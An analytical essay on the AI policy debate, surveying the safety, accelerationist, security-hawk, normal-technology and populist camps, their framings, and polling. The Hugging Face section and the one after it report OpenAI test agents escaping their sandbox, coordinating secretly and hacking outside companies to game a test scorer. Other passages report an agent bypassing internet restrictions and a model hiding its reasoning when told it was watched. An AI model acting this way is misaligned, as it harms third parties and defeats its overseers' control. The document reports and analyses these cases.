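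Much of the disagreement depends on how long alignment will take compared with how long a lead lasts. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment research, but predicts a lead of less than a month. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks the work needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research now and try very hard for an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei's plan might work within the democracies alone if alignment takes only a year or two, but no company's lead would help much if Lifland is right.

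The advocates of staying ahead also have to explain how anyone would know that the leader was still careful. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Yet Amodei has since written that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind. In reply to Calvin, he listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, among them delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Each of these decisions still left the company free to stay at the front.

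### Which precautionary principle?

The Precautionary Principle has several forms. Andreessen attacks the strong form, which requires proof of safety first, even if waiting has serious downsides. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full proof that something is dangerous is no excuse for putting off cost-effective protection.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator who keeps an untested drug from patients protects some of them and lets others die. Sunstein kept a narrower rule for cases where some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can assign them probabilities. In those cases, he argued, people should choose the option that avoids the worst outcome, while still weighing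 the precaution's drawbacks.

The case for pacing needs only the weak form of the precautionary principle, since its supporters claim that the benefits of a moderate delay outweigh its drawbacks. The Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers, as the strong form does, but only for one technology, and Sunstein's rule for catastrophes may be enough to support that. Yudkowsky and Soares need no special principle, because if disaster is nearly certain, as they argue, an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits rules out building superintelligence.

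The rule for catastrophes gives no clear answer when both options could end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks an American halt would let a dictatorship build superintelligence still has to estimate how likely each catastrophe is. The policy of staying ahead rests on such a comparison. Katja Grace, who led the best-known surveys of AI researchers, replies that the two errors differ in kind. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that people can restart AI development after stopping it, and will probably want to if the benefits are so great. She compares refusing to stop for fear of never restarting to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. Her reply is a good answer to the worry that a halt would be permanent, but a weaker one to the worry that a rival wouldn't stop.

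### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, in a locked environment. The agents reached the open internet and, trying to score higher on the test, broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

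In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. It judged that their main aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Drawing on that investigation, Amodei stresses that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and attacked targets unrelated to their task.

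Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends nobody chose for them and that people can no longer correct them. The incident met the first condition but not the second, because OpenAI could still correct the systems. The attack is good evidence for the safety camp's claim that training a system for a score can lead it to pursue that score in ways its makers would have forbidden. It gives much less support to the camp's claim that an AI might hide a long-term plan until it is strong enough to act, because the agents' actions were aimed at understanding the test in front of them.

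Others attribute the July attack to negligence. Anthropic's models had also hacked outside organisations during tests, and the company told Congress that misconfigured tests were a better explanation than misaligned goals, in a letter it later walked back. A faulty barrier explains how an agent got out, but not why it then attacked someone. Still, if better barriers would have prevented the attack, the remedy might be competent engineering rather than a slower industry. Amodei responds that a swarm with the same tendencies and greater abilities could do catastrophic harm, though this is a forecast that the July attack can't confirm.

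### The pauses that followed

The attack led OpenAI to stop some of its own work. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August the company announced that it had taken a two-week pause from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access.

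So companies can pause without a treaty or a law, which counts against the bleakest version of the claim about competition. But these pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to go on. After the August pause, outside testers found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours.

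### What experts estimate

Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher surveyed by AI Impacts, a research group, sees roughly a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". That slightly overstates the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the group's largest survey, drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The questions covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent on two wordings and 10 percent on a third, which was specifically about a failure to control AI.

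Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others. Small changes of wording also changed the answers a great deal. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation consists of tasks. People who answer this way haven't worked out the probabilities they report. Being good at building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting what it will do to the world.

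Well-known individuals give similar figures. La Tercera's *La gran discusión sobre la IA* reports that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI destroying society within a decade at 10 percent, and that Hinton told the BBC this estimate was not unreasonable. These estimates are not independent, because these people read the same arguments and each other's work, but they do refute the charge that only outsiders to the field are afraid.

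### Objections

Andreessen complains that nobody can test a prediction of extinction. LeCun adds an example from 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back its largest GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. *保安全还是保速度* ("Safety or speed?") (Lü, 2026) reports that LeCun laughed at the time and now says people should laugh again. The example is a fair warning against false alarms, but GPT-2 was a weak text generator, and its successors have hacked companies.

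Safety advocates can test whether models act against instructions, cooperate in secret or behave differently when they detect a test. Evidence on all three already exists, and consistently good results would weaken the case for slowing or stopping. But advocates can't test whether such behaviour would lead to disaster without risking one. As models get better at recognising tests, developers' claims that their systems are safe also become harder to check.

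Critics also complain that the safety camp multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, a method that could justify almost any sacrifice. In Vice's 2023 article *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face called the risk "very hypothetical" compared with pandemics and climate change. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on the probability. If a critic gives each of the four claims an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is about 6 percent. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. If the critic gives each claim only 10 percent, the result is 1 in 10,000, and the case for a sacrifice as large as prohibition would depend very heavily on the size of the loss. Pacing requires less sacrifice, so a smaller probability could justify it.

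The objection about power applies unequally to the three policies. LeCun regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. The policy of staying ahead is the most open to this objection, since it succeeds only if a particular company leads. Amodei's pacing plan is open to it too, because he says coordination would let the leading developers slow down without sacrificing commercial advantage. A suspicious competitor would expect them to want that, and he wrote it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm and states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. But according to Mowshowitz, a leaked Anthropic draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law.

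None of the leading laboratories would obviously profit from prohibition, since all of them would have to give up the product they are racing to build. Prohibition would instead give power to governments, which would need to find out who is training what and be able to stop them.

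## Security hawks, sceptics and populists

Neither accelerationists nor safety advocates can easily pass or block a law without help, and their possible allies have other priorities. Security hawks care most about China. Sceptics think both camps exaggerate what AI will soon do. Populists want to protect workers and children from AI companies.

### The hawks' case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the last essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he predicts superintelligence before the end of the decade and rejects both main camps. He thinks the doomers' proposals are naive and ignore the threat from dictatorships. He says the e/accs can deny the risks only because they don't really expect AGI, just "cool chatbots". His own position, which he calls AGI realism, is that superintelligence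 is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are real but manageable.

In another essay of the series, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Once AI can do research, a country could set billions of automated scientists to work on weapons, and decades of military progress would take a few years. His example of such a gap is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

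Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner also has to argue that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear-armed enemy. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to slip across the border and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, adds that the leader could use its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, widening its lead.

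Aschenbrenner believes China could compete, because it builds power plants much faster than the United States and could steal American algorithms or model weights. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months of cheating might win everything. He therefore applies the policy of staying ahead to countries instead of companies, and expects safety to come from an American lead. A two-year lead would let the United States spend six months on alignment, while a two-month lead would not.

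*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a similar view of the race, with each state choosing between deploying AGI first and waiting. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps everyone alive as long as the other side can retaliate, so the more destructive a war would be, the less tempting it is to strike first. In the AGI race, the model assumes that waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe and that whoever comes second ends up with almost nothing. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *D* the damage, a state faces the same expected loss, *p* × *D*, whether it goes first or waits, so even a very large *D* does not deter it from going first.

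Hawks in Washington had adopted much of this by the end of 2024. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, published 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Axios (2025) linked the proposal to a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

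### Would a nuclear deterrent survive?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks it would. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

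Fearon compares past wars between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can prevail if it cares more about the outcome. Even if AI made a country far richer or gave it far better drones, it would still have to compete with a nuclear rival by accepting that risk.

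To escape nuclear deterrence, a country would need to be able to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in one strike or stop nearly every weapon used in retaliation. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If there were 500 targets, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being destroyed, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that at least one survived. The defender could use decoys to make success even less likely. Missile defence is harder still, in Fearon's view, because a state that could not get its missiles through could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance.

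According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, even a strike that destroyed 95 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough weapons to do vast damage to the United States. Few leaders would take that risk without certainty, which AI cannot provide.

Fearon also objects to crediting superintelligence with any power that physics allows, because this turns the debate into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that such an assumption would not even justify a race to build superintelligence, since nobody could safely trust their own government with godlike powers. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict which line of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

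The best reply is that Fearon's countermeasures would take time to put in place, and a state that saw the need too late might not have enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could protect its forces. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to adapt, but AI might advance too quickly for that.

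However, the attacker also has to build things. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do most of that work. Whether a decisive advantage is possible therefore depends less on how clever AI becomes than on whether it speeds up construction as much as invention. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the same weak point, since a state that can still destroy its rival's cities has not lost everything.

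Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, criticise Fearon for doubting that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, arguing that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is true, but it doesn't justify the hawks' confidence. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance", but no one can know that about machines whose abilities they can't describe.

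Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in the Kreps and colleagues volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that the mere impression that a rival can locate missiles and submarines could undermine deterrence. Fearon accepts that mutual fear could be dangerous in a crisis, though he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely.

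His conclusion is also limited to the vital interests that a nuclear deterrent protects. He allows that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that escape control. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and he thinks the United States and China share an interest in preventing that. If he is right, the hawks have reason to keep military technology from China, but much less reason to race for AGI as if the country's survival depended on it.

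### Where hawks and accelerationists part

Hausenloy (2025), writing in UnHerd, divides the hawks into those who want to accelerate American AI and those who want to obstruct China's. Someone who fears only China will tend to choose acceleration. Hausenloy argues that obstruction becomes more attractive the more an official fears AI itself, because beating China is of little use if the United States then loses control of its own AI.

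Hawks who favour acceleration largely agree with accelerationists on domestic policy. Both want faster permits for data centres and power plants, and both oppose rules that slow American laboratories. Senator Ted Cruz expressed their shared view on his podcast, saying that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Hausenloy suspects that many accelerationists invoke China mainly to argue against regulation.

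The alliance has a limit even at home. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI and that the leading laboratories will merge, more or less voluntarily. Andreessen objects to a cartel of government-approved suppliers, so he would hardly welcome a single supplier under government direction.

The camps disagree openly over sales abroad. Nvidia wants customers for its chips, and Hausenloy reports that it has lobbied against export controls. Aschenbrenner accuses the e/accs of being unable to resist dictators' money and wants America, not "some dictator in the Middle East", to control the core infrastructure for AGI. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found his predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, partly because Washington loosened export controls when Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security. The hawks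 have not given up. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the Commission's November 2026 report found that China still had much less computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions, and that Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia.

Hawks disagree about open-weight models. Hausenloy's obstructers want American weights kept secret, since China has plenty of talent and would gain a great deal from free models. But in a joint investigation published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China were concerned about Chinese weights coming to America. They found that American companies already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, because these are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compare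 the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying until Congress had to pay billions to remove it.

Their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. If that means American open-weight models good enough to displace the Chinese ones, these hawks' position is close to Zuckerberg's. It would be hard to combine with secrecy, because anyone in China could download the American models too. The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and open weights would make that extraction easier.

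Some hawks end up nearer to the safety camp. One proposal from the obstructers is to deter a Chinese superintelligence by threatening countermeasures, including cyberattacks on research facilities. In the most extreme version that Hausenloy describes, the United States would give up its own superintelligence in exchange for an agreement that let it verify that China had done the same. Hawks could support this without fearing rogue machines, because a Chinese superintelligence is the outcome they most want to avoid.

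### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject an assumption that hawks and safety advocates share, that whoever has the best model soon has great power. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages: the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods may improve every month while products take decades to spread. Their main example is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work, and the benefits hardly appeared in the productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Adoption is slower still where a mistake could kill someone, as in medicine, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be.

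They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can do only what its surroundings allow, and people decide how much access to give it. Engineers already build reliable systems out of unreliable parts by limiting permissions, monitoring behaviour and adding automatic cut-offs. They think most future work will consist of this kind of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to prohibition. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers instead of in the model. Governments that wanted to limit capable models to a few companies would have to restrain every competent developer in the world indefinitely. They would also concentrate AI in those companies, so a failure at one of them could affect everybody.

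Economic evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson observes that Americans are turning against AI before they have really felt its effects. He cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on the three years after ChatGPT appeared. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 6 percent, or 16 percent after adjustment for other factors, while employment of older workers rose. Critics attribute some of this to interest rates. Even if AI caused all of it, the fall is a serious loss for one group but far from a general collapse of work. Institutions have also slowed AI down, much as the theory predicts. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025.

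Some products have spread quickly, though. Webster notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Using a cheap model doesn't require a new factory. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. This is a problem for a policy of resilience, because a company can't defend itself against faults in software it doesn't know it is running.

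Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to defend for AI research itself. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts does not slow down a laboratory that uses its own product, and Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic. They can answer that code is only one part of research, and that experiments still take time and chips. But if AI did begin to improve itself quickly, the danger could arise without the rest of the economy adopting it.

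The July attack on Hugging Face offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI's controls failed, although they were the sort that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, a locked environment and agents kept apart from one another. But resilience worked as it should, because an ordinary company's defences caught what the developer had missed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

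A reader could reasonably accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy and still want special rules for the few laboratories where AI does much of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor would resist strict licensing, but they favour transparency and better information for governments, so they may disagree with supporters of such rules less about policy than about theory.

### Harm that is already happening

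Timnit Gebru led research on AI ethics at Google until December 2020, when she and the company parted over a paper about large language models. (She says Google fired her, and Google said she resigned.) *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, describes a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. When a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter was itself a form of hype. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" made AI products sound magical and hid the people and companies responsible for what those products did.

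They wanted attention on the workers who label data, often for very low pay, on the use of people's writing and pictures without permission, on the concentration of power in a few companies, and on surveillance. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and a law that applies only to superintelligence would not cover such a case.

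The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, extends the criticism to the race with China. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* describes AGI as the argument to end all other arguments. If a machine that can solve every problem is only a few years away, objections about wages, water or privacy seem petty, and the companies that claim to be building it can ask for land, electricity and freedom from regulation. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* is similarly scornful of both sides of the debate and finds visions of competition for AGI hardly more reassuring than visions of a robot apocalypse.

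The claim that both larger camps exaggerate AI's power now looks partly wrong. When critics called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, few people expected one to break into other companies' computers. But the case for acting on present harms doesn't depend on AI being weak. A poor system can send an innocent man to jail as easily as a good one can, and more capable systems would give their owners more power over workers and customers.

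It is less clear that concern about extinction draws attention away from these harms. Legislators can work on both, and some measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, help with both. The conflict is over what a law covers, because if Congress regulated only the few most expensive models, the software that employers and police forces use would be exempt.

### Populists of the right and left

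The populist right has little formal power over AI policy but a large audience. Hausenloy finds two overlapping groups in it. Religious traditionalists object to the attempt to build "machine gods", which they compare to the Tower of Babel. Pope Leo XIV used the same image in his 2026 encyclical on AI, according to Ferguson. The second group is workers who lost out from globalisation and don't want to lose out again from automation. Both groups see rich young engineers in California making decisions for everyone else. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked on Joe Rogan's podcast why people shouldn't simply blow up the data centres.

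Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri speaks mostly for workers. He says AI is "working against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Ferguson adds that many Republicans remember when technology companies removed conservative posts, sometimes working with the government, and fear that AI will give the same companies more control over what people read.

On the left, Senator Sanders's argument starts with who owns the technology. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate committee for health and labour published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They based the figure on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks it could do, so it is a weak forecast. Sanders proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and a share of company profits for employees. Progressive Democrats such as Elizabeth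 Warren add the older complaint that a few technology companies have too much market power.

Some populists share the safety camp's forecast. Bannon expects superintelligence "far more powerful than human beings", and in October 2025 he signed a statement against building it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Many others side with the safety camp for different reasons, as the fight over state laws shows. State legislators had introduced around 370 AI measures by June 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-controlled chambers. A federal ban on state regulation would override laws on children's chatbots, automated hiring and the testing of frontier models, so every group that values one of those laws has a reason to oppose the ban, even if the groups disagree about which law matters most. In December 2025 an advertising campaign urged Congress to pass such a ban. The campaign failed, and Ferguson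 cites Bannon's opposition as one reason.

Passing a law is harder, because its supporters have to agree on what it says. The bill that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 might attract several groups. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. Safety advocates could vote for it because they fear losing control of AI, and populists because they don't trust the companies to test their own products. But Republicans who worry about censorship may dislike giving a federal agency power over what models can output, and progressives may want to regulate hiring software first.

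The alliance could also weaken if jobs hold up and companies make their products safe for children. Populists would then have less reason to keep fighting, but the safety camp's main worry would remain.

The table shows the likeliest allies of each group. Restraint abroad includes both keeping chips and models from rivals and making agreements with them.

| Group | Main fear | Ally on domestic rules | Ally on restraint abroad |
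|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Delay | Hawks who would accelerate America | None steady: Nvidia opposes chip controls, Zuckerberg supports them |
| Safety camp | Loss of control | Populists of both kinds | Hawks who would obstruct China |
| Hawks who would accelerate America | China reaching AGI first | Accelerationists | Other hawks, on chips |
| Hawks who would obstruct China | A Chinese superintelligence | Safety camp, on testing and security | Safety camp |
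| "Normal technology" school | Brittle controls and concentrated power | Present-harms researchers on rules for particular uses; accelerationists against licensing | None: it doubts that nonproliferation can work |
| Present-harms researchers | Corporate control, surveillance and exploitation | Populist left | None: they reject the race frame |
| Populist right | Lost work, harm to families, power of technology companies | Populist left and safety camp | Hawks on chips, but not on military escalation |
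| Populist left | Lost jobs and concentrated ownership | Populist right and safety camp | No settled ally |

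## How each side frames its case, and how voters respond

New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. When Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law, ran for Congress, an advertisement against him said that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). Others could describe the same law as an early warning of danger, a handicap in the contest with China, or a restraint on rich companies. Each description is a frame, meaning that it presents a problem in a way that makes one remedy look natural.

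Frames often work by comparison. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces how different comparisons have led governments to different rules. Officials who think of AI as a product want safety checks before it reaches the market. Those who liken it to a social media platform think of users' rights to an explanation or a correction. Comparing AI to nuclear plants suggests testing and certification, while comparing it to the steam engine suggests subsidies. Even an accurate frame can mislead, because it directs attention to some facts and away from others.

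### Four frames

People who use **the race with China** stress that a rival could overtake the United States. They say less about dangers that would hit both countries, or about the competition among American companies, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes as the only real race to AGI. The frame makes slowness look like the worst mistake, but it doesn't settle what to do, and both sides of the debate over open-weight models have appealed to the need to beat China. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict these models, arguing that American leadership depended on them. More than 100 companies signed it, according to the Internet Governance Project. Meanwhile, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI were privately warning Washington that Chinese firms were catching up by training their models on the output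 of American ones.

Arguments about **extinction** focus on an outcome that nobody could reverse. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by MIRI with Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. In MIRI's account, all of humanity loses if superintelligence has the wrong aims, so it matters much less who gains or loses from AI before then. MIRI therefore wants a remedy as large as the danger, including international coordination and an "off switch".

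Oldenburg and Papyshev criticize all three groups for treating AI's course as fixed, which they say narrows the debate to extremes. This criticism fits Andreessen better than MIRI, whose call for an off switch implies that it thinks someone could use one. They also used only one text for each group, and a movement is least likely to discuss compromise in a manifesto.

The **innovation against red tape** frame presents each rule as a burden and safety as something that slows progress. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues find the same pattern in older disputes. After Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, critics spoke of a "drug lag" that kept good medicines from patients. The frame leaves out what a particular rule requires and what would happen without it. It also combines the demand for one national law with the demand for light regulation. Complying with a patchwork of fifty different laws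 is expensive, which supports having one national law, but that law could be strict. Opponents of regulation need a separate argument for making it light.

The fourth frame sets **ordinary people against big technology companies**. It emphasises who owns AI, who pays for its electricity and whose job it might take. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The natural remedies are taxes, moratoriums on data centres, and congressional investigations. This frame largely leaves out other countries and hides disagreements among the companies. Anthropic, for example, had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the network that spent heavily to support Bores.

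### How executives used the race with China

The framing of AI as a race took hold in Washington in 2017, after China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how American companies have used this framing in their 2026 paper "When the chips are down". One of the co-authors gives a longer account in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

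In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. A year later Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Wang, who then ran the defence contractor Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".

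The companies used the frame for many purposes. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website that warned Californians that SB-1047, the safety-testing bill, would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Some Senate witnesses went further and treated regulation itself as Chinese. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes the head of DeepMedia, an AI company, cautioning senators against "the Chinese model approach" and its state-driven rules.

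This record shows that executives used the frame when they wanted something, which is why the AI Now Institute calls it a critical asset for American firms. The record is weaker evidence that the frame worked. Scale received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done in Washington. But one official who looked into Altman's claim concluded it was a sales pitch, and after years of such warnings the Senate still rejected the 2025 measure against state AI laws almost unanimously.

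Both companies that oppose regulation and people who feared AI promoted the idea of a race, and it served the aims of both. Amodei used it to argue for chip controls. Transformer also describes the role of research groups supported by the safety funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

An argument can be convenient for a company and still be true. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger claim that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this claim, add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed, even if it is not racing now. Sacks heard a small example of the story's effect at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, where a Chinese participant told her that the Action Plan, which opens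 by announcing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

Trump's September 2026 order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" changed the vocabulary of all four frames. According to an opinion article in TPM, an American political news site, he calls the name "the highly accepted new and more accurate term" and says people who refuse to use it will be "THE ENEMY!" In October, Musk pledged to rename his AI company, SpaceXAI, to SpaceXSI.

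The article criticizes the new name on three grounds. It makes a dangerous goal sound normal, so people ask how to win the race instead of whether to build the technology at all. It also encourages the race. Finally, it weakens a warning, because safety advocates had used "superintelligence" for a future threshold and the president now uses it for existing products.

The second criticism is the least persuasive, since Trump had refused to slow down two weeks before he signed the order. The third seems right, because someone who learned the word from the White House might reasonably think that the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want to ban ChatGPT.

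A defender of the new name can reply that it changes no rule, since the order temporarily defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. That makes the change less alarming, but it also undermines Trump's claim that the name is accurate, because the technology has not changed. The name might even work against him, because many people first heard the word in warnings about human extinction and may find ordinary software more frightening under its new label.

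### What the polls measure

CNBC's All-America Economic Survey found that 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it, while 32 percent wanted development to continue. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* also reports that 63 percent would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of their homes. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's November exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

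The pause question offers a halt that ends when Congress acts, so people who mainly want rules and people who mainly want to stop could both say yes. It also doesn't mention China. Voters who support a pause might change their minds if told that Chinese companies would carry on, or support it more firmly if told that those companies would stop too. Measuring this would take a survey experiment that puts different versions of the question to randomly chosen halves of a sample. The 52 percent comes from a single question, so it is not evidence that voters would accept falling behind China.

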